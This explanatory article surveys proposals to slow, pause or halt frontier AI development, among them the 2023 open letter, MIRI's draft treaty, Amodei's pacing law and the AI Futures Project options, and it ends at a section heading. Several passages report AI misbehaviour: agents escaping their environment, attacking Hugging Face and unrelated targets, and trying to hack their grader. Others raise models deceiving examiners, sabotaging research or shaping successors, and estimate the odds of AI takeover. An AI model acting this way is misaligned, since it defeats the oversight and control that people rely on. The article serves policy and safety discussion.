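# Slowing or halting AI development: political feasibility and the dangers of an abrupt stop

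## What it means to slow, pause or halt AI development

Slowing or halting AI development means deliberately limiting the work that produces more capable AI systems. Some supporters want governments to stop that work for years under an international agreement, while others want a pause of months or only a slowdown. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and it returned in 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies began to call for a slower pace. The effect of such a limit depends heavily on which part of the work it restricts.

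### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most are large language models, programs containing a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that together determine what the program writes in response to an input. Training sets those numbers. It requires data (mostly text), compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and algorithms, the methods that use data and compute to produce a working model. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

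Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these errors, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well the pretrained model compresses the information in text. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good results. On Kaplan's account, this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and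 behave as helpful and honest assistants.

Running a finished model, called inference, is separate from training. The parameters no longer change, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The large American developers mostly keep their parameters on servers they control and sell access. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and China encourages its developers to release models this way.

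Very few companies can make a frontier model, and the most obvious reason is cost. An AFP explainer published by Geo News, *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), puts the investment at stake among the leading competitors at hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies use their revenue to buy more compute, which helps those already ahead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

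Know-how is also scarce. An Anthropic text reposted by 53AI divides the work into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and judging what to try next). Companies guard what they learn this way. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined the speed of Anthropic's research from the inside. Anthropic blacked out a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the report gives the stated reason as the risk that it could speed up other developers. A limit on frontier development would therefore need to bind only a handful of companies at first, which is a large part of why some people think it could work.

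### What could stop, and what would carry on

A government or company can intervene at five points: large training runs, research on better methods, the construction of data centres, the release of new models, and the use of models already released.

"Stopping AI" can refer to several measures with different effects. If large training runs stop, researchers can still test ideas on small models. A ban on research would cover those experiments, but it would be much harder to enforce, because developing a better method may take only a few people and some ordinary computers, which are hard to detect. A halt to data-centre construction leaves existing chips running, so it slows developers only once they need more. Blocking a model's release keeps it from the public, but its developer can still use it internally. A ban on use is the only one of these measures that takes away something people already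 rely on.

OpenAI announced a partial pause in August 2026. Its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack in OpenAI's own safety rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

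The pause covered training and some internal research. OpenAI announced no interruption to the models its customers were using, and smaller training runs continued, partly to collect evidence needed for the large run. In early September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) credited with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Users notice a stop in training, if at all, as a delay in the release of new models.

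Two months earlier the US government had done the reverse. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available, and the order did not restrict the training of new ones. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the suspension ended about three weeks later. Anthropic could obey within hours because the models ran on servers it controlled. An open-weight model could not be withdrawn this way, because neither the developer nor a government can recall the parameters once people have copied them.

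The last option is to restrict a model's release, which both governments and companies have done. OpenAI delayed the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers after US officials found capabilities similar to those that led to the order against Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased system, "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic held it back. A company can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor, and a rule that covered only release would not prevent this.

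### Halt, pause and pacing

Proposals also differ in how much they would slow development, and for how long. A halt stops the development of more capable models, either indefinitely or for years. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvements in capabilities without stopping them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports pacing but expects that "progress will still seem fast".

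People in the industry use the words loosely. OpenAI presented its two-week stop as evidence that it was "pacing model development". Strictly speaking, it paused one kind of training on some models, which slowed its development overall.

In July 2026, staff of the leading companies, including Amodei, published an influential statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. This is a weaker request than a call to slow, pause or halt it. The Decoder pointed out that the signers did not want a stop or a pause, only the ability to brake if necessary. They reasoned that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that there is not yet a way to slow everyone together.

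### The 2023 letter and the kinds of pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, opened the public argument. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

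The signers asked for less than is often assumed. They wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they wanted research to continue on making existing systems safer and more accurate. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute used to create new models, and argued that this point had come. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

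No pause followed, and developers went on to train much stronger models. By July, Elon Musk, one of the signers, had his own AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the proposal unrealistic and said it would help bad actors.

Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. They still disagreed, even about what "pause" meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog essay on the debate, sorted the proposed pauses into three kinds, a classification people still use.

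The letter proposed a simple pause, in which everyone stops for six months or some other fixed period. This was meant to give researchers time to learn how to control AI systems, and society time to prepare. The organisers found nobody to defend the idea. Most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might have no effect. If it did slow companies down, chips would keep improving in the meantime and AI progress might jump when the pause ended, a problem known as overhang. Any company or country that ignored the pause would also catch up or pull ahead.

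Supporters of a "surgical pause" tried to improve the timing by saving the pause for just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced models to experiment on. They would also base the pause's length on the leader's advantage over its rivals. A leader two years ahead could spend almost two years on safety and still come first. The proposal is attractive partly because a single company could carry it out without anyone's permission. But the company would need to know how close the danger is and how large its lead is, and it may not be able to find out in time. Supporters answered that it should estimate both conservatively.

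The regulatory pause addressed a different problem, the lack of any plan for the time gained. David Manheim, a participant, proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. It would approve small models and routine uses of existing ones with little review, and test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, for instance by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Development would resume when the agency was ready, not on a fixed date. The plan depends on the tests working, so it would fail if a model could deceive its examiners or do damage from inside the test environment. People who expected such models argued for a total stop.

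There was some agreement that a successful pause would need a ban on models above some threshold, such as the training compute of GPT-4. Governments would also need to monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join the pause. Most participants thought any pause would have to end eventually, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would make frontier training possible on ordinary computers. Manheim was surprised by how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents were attacking something other than what supporters had in mind.

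### Where things stand in December 2026

The leading AI companies are American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Chinese developers are the main followers. The biggest change since 2023 is that AI now does more of the development work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is therefore already partly under way.

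The best outside measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that it guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The same calculation on models from all developers gave 1.4 times the earlier rate, so the doubling may not hold for the field as a whole. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk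 of catastrophe from them was low.

By these figures, a slowdown that only cancelled the acceleration at Anthropic would return the company to roughly its speed in 2024 and 2025, which hardly anyone called slow at the time. The figures also make a halt more complicated. If existing models do much of the research, they could continue doing it under a ban on large training runs.

### Two questions and three positions

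The debate now centers on two questions. Is it politically possible for governments and companies to slow the development of advanced AI and sustain the slowdown? And could a sudden stop or slowdown itself cause a crisis, by letting others take the lead, making progress faster once development resumes, or shocking an economy that has borrowed heavily for AI?

People who want an enforced halt believe that developers are not on course to make much more capable systems safe, so governments must jointly stop the work and enforce the ban. Supporters of a controlled slowdown believe that a halt is neither achievable nor desirable, but that governments and the leading companies can and should slow frontier development enough for safety work to keep up. Opponents of any halt believe it would do more harm than good, because the least careful developers would carry on and the eventual restart would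 be more dangerous than steady progress. Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that most such differences are about predictions, which evidence can inform, rather than values.

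## The case for an enforced international halt

People who want an enforced halt argue first that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than people at every mental task. The most detailed plan for a halt is a treaty drafted by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) traces the control problem to the way companies make models. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour as code they can read and correct. No one can adjust a model's parameters by hand to give it a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will act in a situation unlike its training.

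Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to solve it in time, because they have not solved even much easier problems. In 2025 users could still trick frontier models into giving answers that the developers had tried to block, and some models exploited loopholes in their tasks or lied to users. People can correct a weak system after it misbehaves, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone before anyone could correct it, either to stop people building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

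The case for a halt can be made without certainty that AI would cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Governments already require strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is loose, because the 10% is a judgement, while engineers can estimate much of a reactor's risk from tests of its parts. But even a much lower figure would be high by the nuclear industry's standards.

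### Why the limit would come early

Supporters of the surgical pause would save the stop for the last moment before AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can identify that moment, because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They want the limit set well short of any plausible danger point, since stopping too early delays some benefits but the consequences of stopping too late might be irreversible. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI reasons the same way, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as if an uncertain deadline will fall on the earliest possible date.

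A halt is also more practical before a dangerous model exists, because governments then need only control training. Once one exists, they would also have to control what people do with finished models, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

On its own, this reasoning could justify a limit at almost any level, because some uncertainty about where danger begins always remains. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on experience with existing models. The smallest models they would monitor have so far appeared harmless, and their ban would begin slightly below the scale of some near-frontier 2025 models, which they did not expect to be dangerous.

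### The October 2025 statement

A simpler demand had already attracted wide support. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) gives the two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for the work.

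The signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and political opposites such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counted eight Nobel laureates and almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

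The signers did not all read the statement the same way. Russell, who signed it, described it as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement does not specify who would judge that scientists had reached a consensus, or how governments would enforce the prohibition. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one answer. It would stop far more than superintelligence, because they think nobody knows how far below superintelligence a safe limit lies.

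### The draft agreement

The draft has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead because they have the most advanced AI, and other countries would join them. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and update the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

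The limits on training use FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
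| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts GPT-4, the model that the 2023 letter used as its ceiling, above 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times the limit. A university laboratory with 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at a realistic rate of use. A three-day training run there would use about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the laboratory would not have to tell anyone about it. The run would cross the monitoring threshold after 7.3 days and reach the limit after two years.

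The hardware limit is the same 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A laboratory could keep two eight-chip H100 servers without registering them, but a third in the same building would make them a covered cluster. Each government would have 120 days to register its covered clusters and gather them into monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. An appendix sets a slower timetable for finding the clusters: those above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This timetable evidently assumes that the smallest clusters will miss the treaty's 120-day deadline.

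Limits on chips would not be enough, because training methods also improve. The draft therefore restricts research on more powerful or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Members would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing work on the most dangerous topics. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

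If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, whether or not it had joined the agreement. Enforcement against the two leading countries looks weaker, because a short-notice inspection requires consensus on the council. Either country could block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

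The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The authors suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also first need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build the superintelligence. Meeting these conditions could take decades. They appear in the authors' explanation, not in the treaty's articles, and both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to any amendment, which adds to the fear that a halt might never end.

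They do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so their illustrative path has six stages. In the first, the United States and China promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips. In the second, the two countries exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of large training runs. They negotiate the limits and test inspections in the third stage, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and building superintelligence safely.

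### Why a few years might not be enough

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They object to fixing the length in advance, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and leaders can end a long halt early if the work goes well. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would need years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power among those who control the technology.

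The main argument for a shorter pause is that AI could do the alignment research. The authors reply that the first systems able to do this research may not be good enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Researchers would also have to trust the early systems or find a way to get honest work from systems they did not trust. The authors say these are reasons to doubt the plan, but do not prove that it would fail.

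### Political will

The authors admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They expect it to develop once leaders understand the risk, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. MIRI adds that an alarming accident or a surge of public support could change that quickly.

The conduct of the AI companies suggests that understanding the danger is not enough to make them stop. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both run companies that build frontier models. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, and report Musk's view that the race would go on without him. They call the situation a collective action problem, in which each developer sees little gain in stopping alone. If so, leaders would have to believe in the danger and also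 trust their rivals to stop, and that trust depends on inspections that nobody has yet tried at this scale.

Governments have moved a little since then. In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed calls for coordination, capacity-building and pacing, which is well short of a halt, but wanted practical measures (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Days later his colleague Brakel responded to a joint statement by heads of state, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026).

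PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* is more optimistic. It argues that the public already wants a pause, that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, and that governments have banned dangerous technologies before. It cites almost 70% support for a pause and over 60% for a treaty banning human-level AI, but these poll figures are old and undated. Newer surveys also show majority support for restrictions, though advocates published them. In the October 2025 poll that Hardin reports, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. In a survey published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, 76% agreed that AI systems must not be designed to have dangerous abilities such as autonomous self-improvement.

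PauseAI also claims that a ban in the United States alone, or even California, would be enough at first because China is "pretty far behind". This is out of date, since Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if America stopped alone. PauseAI itself says, on its page about what might go wrong, that national pauses could fail, and it calls for a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force.

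PauseAI also argues that a pause should last until developers can build provably safe AI, so that careless companies could not use it to catch up and then release something dangerous. Clear conditions for resuming would guard against a permanent taboo. To prevent an overhang, PauseAI would also stop research on better chips. It quotes a warning that chips would become 16 times more cost-effective in ten years, but that figure extrapolates a trend from 2006 to 2021. Its proposed ceilings (10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP or abilities beyond GPT-4) also date from an earlier generation of models, and developers have long since passed them.

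PauseAI offers less of an answer to the problem of political compromise. It concedes that a badly enforced treaty, or a pause in only one country, might be worse than no pause at all. Its proposed remedy is for campaigners to be clear and consistent about what they want.

### Secret facilities and cheaper methods

The hardest problem for any such treaty is cheating that inspectors cannot detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They estimate that 100 hidden H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about four months. The low limit provides a margin, since the same chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still less than GPT-4 used.

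Better training methods would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. In December 2025 their own group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed might fall 60-fold a year, in which case the same drop would take less than 14 months.

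The authors' main reply is the research ban. Those rates describe a field in which thousands of people work openly on better methods, and the authors estimate that only hundreds are critical to frontier development, few enough for governments to track. Inspectors would also test the models the treaty allows, and lower the limits if the models became too capable. The authors concede that a few people with ordinary computers might still develop a different kind of AI unnoticed, and that the treaty would not survive if they succeeded. Destroying all AI chips would greatly slow a breakout, perhaps by a decade or more, but the authors rejected this because people would lose the use of existing AI.

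Scher and colleagues assumed in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research themselves. METR's estimates of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work make that assumption hard to maintain. Inspectors would therefore have to check what finished models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that such checks would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

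## The case for a controlled slowdown without a halt

People who favour a controlled slowdown also fear that AI could become too capable for its developers to control. They would let developers keep training new models, but more slowly and with outsiders checking the work. The best-known advocate of this approach is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would have to slow down too.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that two developments had changed his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. By his account, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a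 more capable group of agents with the same faults could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of the surgical pause reasoned much the same way. Amodei's version does not depend on finding the last safe moment to stop, but someone must still judge after each model whether it is safe to go on.

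His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as its own employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

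### A law in five parts

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for a US federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarises the proposal's five parts in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

| Part of the law | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
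| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or further internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervisors |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching gains in safety and security |

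States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports his hope that this would stop self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". A 60-day wait would allow at most six such cycles a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Companies already take months to produce a major new model, so the rule would slow them only somewhat at today's pace, but drastically if AI research began to produce a better model every week. However, the rule does not limit how big each improvement can be, and the previous model could continue the research during the wait.

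Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. This is also the reason that supporters of a halt mainly dispute. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. Scher and colleagues doubt that any amount of care with present methods would be enough for a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly complains that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it. Amodei's essay explains how care could lower the risk, but gives little reason to think that it would lower it far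 enough.

Amodei also defends staying in the race, arguing that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, partly through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says they then take more interest in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, thinks the influence on other companies doesn't justify the acceleration.

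### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic began to follow parts of the outline before any law required it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it. The company also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to better protect the parameters against theft and to improve alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress.

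Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves the programs that detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several of the most senior, are following. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, many with the help of its own models.

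These steps put Anthropic at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he also calls the steps experiments, and nobody outside the company can enforce them. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he recommends for everyone, a gap The Straits Times attributes to pressure from investors and competitors. With a wait that short, the cycle could still repeat 26 times a year. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even two weeks keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

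### What the July letter's supporters want

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, had prepared the way for both essays. IFP, a think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatures from staff at frontier AI companies. The letter asked for help building the tools to slow down, so its signers could still disagree about when to use them.

Supporters of a controlled slowdown disagree about how dangerous AI is, among other things. Mowshowitz collected some of their explanations in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The policy writer Dean Ball wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", and expects AI to go extraordinarily well if people show moderate prudence. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he describes his numbers as very approximate. He would use the extra time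 to study how models work internally, build up independent auditors, automate alignment research and prepare for biological attacks.

Samuel Hammond, another supporter, argues that the same pace of work might no longer be safe. Until recently, human limits kept new models months apart. Researchers used that time to find out what a new model could do, and others used it to fix the software it could attack. If AI systems take over the whole research process, the gaps could shrink to days, so Hammond wants companies to restore the longer gaps deliberately. He projected from the trend in release dates that a new frontier model would arrive about every day by January 2027. Extrapolations like this are fragile, and by the end of November Anthropic had stopped releasing frontier models to the public. But Hammond expected companies to keep many of the later models private, so public releases can't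 show whether he was right.

Hammond prefers an agreement among the companies, with the government giving them a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could share safety practices, pay for independent evaluators and enforce coordinated delays. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for such an exemption a ruse.

### Limits on what goes into research

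*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts pacing methods into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, chiefly compute, that companies spend on improving AI. Safety gates are standards that a company must meet before it develops further. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress in a given time. Leicht wants governments to prepare all three and use them in sequence. He expects the speed of AI to frighten politicians soon, and he thinks that if nobody has a careful method ready, they will use a crude one, such as shutting a laboratory down or telling its chief executive that self-improvement "is now banned". He therefore thinks even people who want fast progress might prefer pacing, because it could prevent a much harsher crackdown.

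The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published a week after the July letter, sets out four options. The group spent less than a week on them and calls them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models for customers. They would keep their revenue but have no chips left for frontier training. Strictly speaking, this is a pause, and Leicht lists almost the same rule among the crude measures he hopes to avoid. The AI Futures Project wants it only as a stopgap, and would skip it if catastrophic abilities still seemed far enough away. A company that saw the ban coming could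 generate and store training data beforehand. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

Another option is to divide up each company's compute. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. The obvious way to cheat is to use customer work to improve capabilities. An outside firm could pay to run the model, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back to the developer. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and auditors inside each company would check that they complied.

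Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would avoid having to separate safety research from capabilities research by making companies publish the results and, with a few exceptions, the code. A company that did capabilities research under the safety heading would then be paying for work that benefits its competitors. But companies would not want to use their best methods in published experiments, so they might learn less from the safety work about the models that matter. The group suggests starting at 5% and raising the share once the rules work.

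### Limits on speed and risk

The AI Futures Project's third option resembles Amodei's waiting period but is much stricter. Only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier could help with AI research. The cycle of self-improvement could then repeat little more than once a year. The public would usually get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it, the reverse of what happens now. The rule would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object, because the rule would slow progress only a little if they are right.

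To enforce it, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but a developer might describe capabilities research as one of these. If the exemptions proved too easy to abuse, the group would remove them.

The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would cap it. As an illustration, the group supposes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI taking over, and that this regime could lower that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the limit would be roughly 1% a month for each. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

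A monthly limit on risk also has a flaw when its purpose is to make the dangerous period last longer, because risk accumulates every month. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches about 42% after 18 months. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same limit would permit about 60%. The government would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer, or the slowdown could increase the total risk it was meant to reduce.

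The AI Futures Project nevertheless considers a risk limit the best option if a government can run it competently. Fixed compute shares would add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group wants that time later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. A risk limit rewards companies for choosing safer methods even if they are less efficient. It would also press a company to withdraw a model caught trying to corrupt its successor, whereas a slowdown alone would leave it in use. The weakness of a risk limit is that it depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked, both of which are harder to do with compute records.

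The United States could begin all this alone. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so America could slow down for a while and speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now, but all favour trying a moderate version immediately, partly to train the auditors.

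### Why rivals might both hold back

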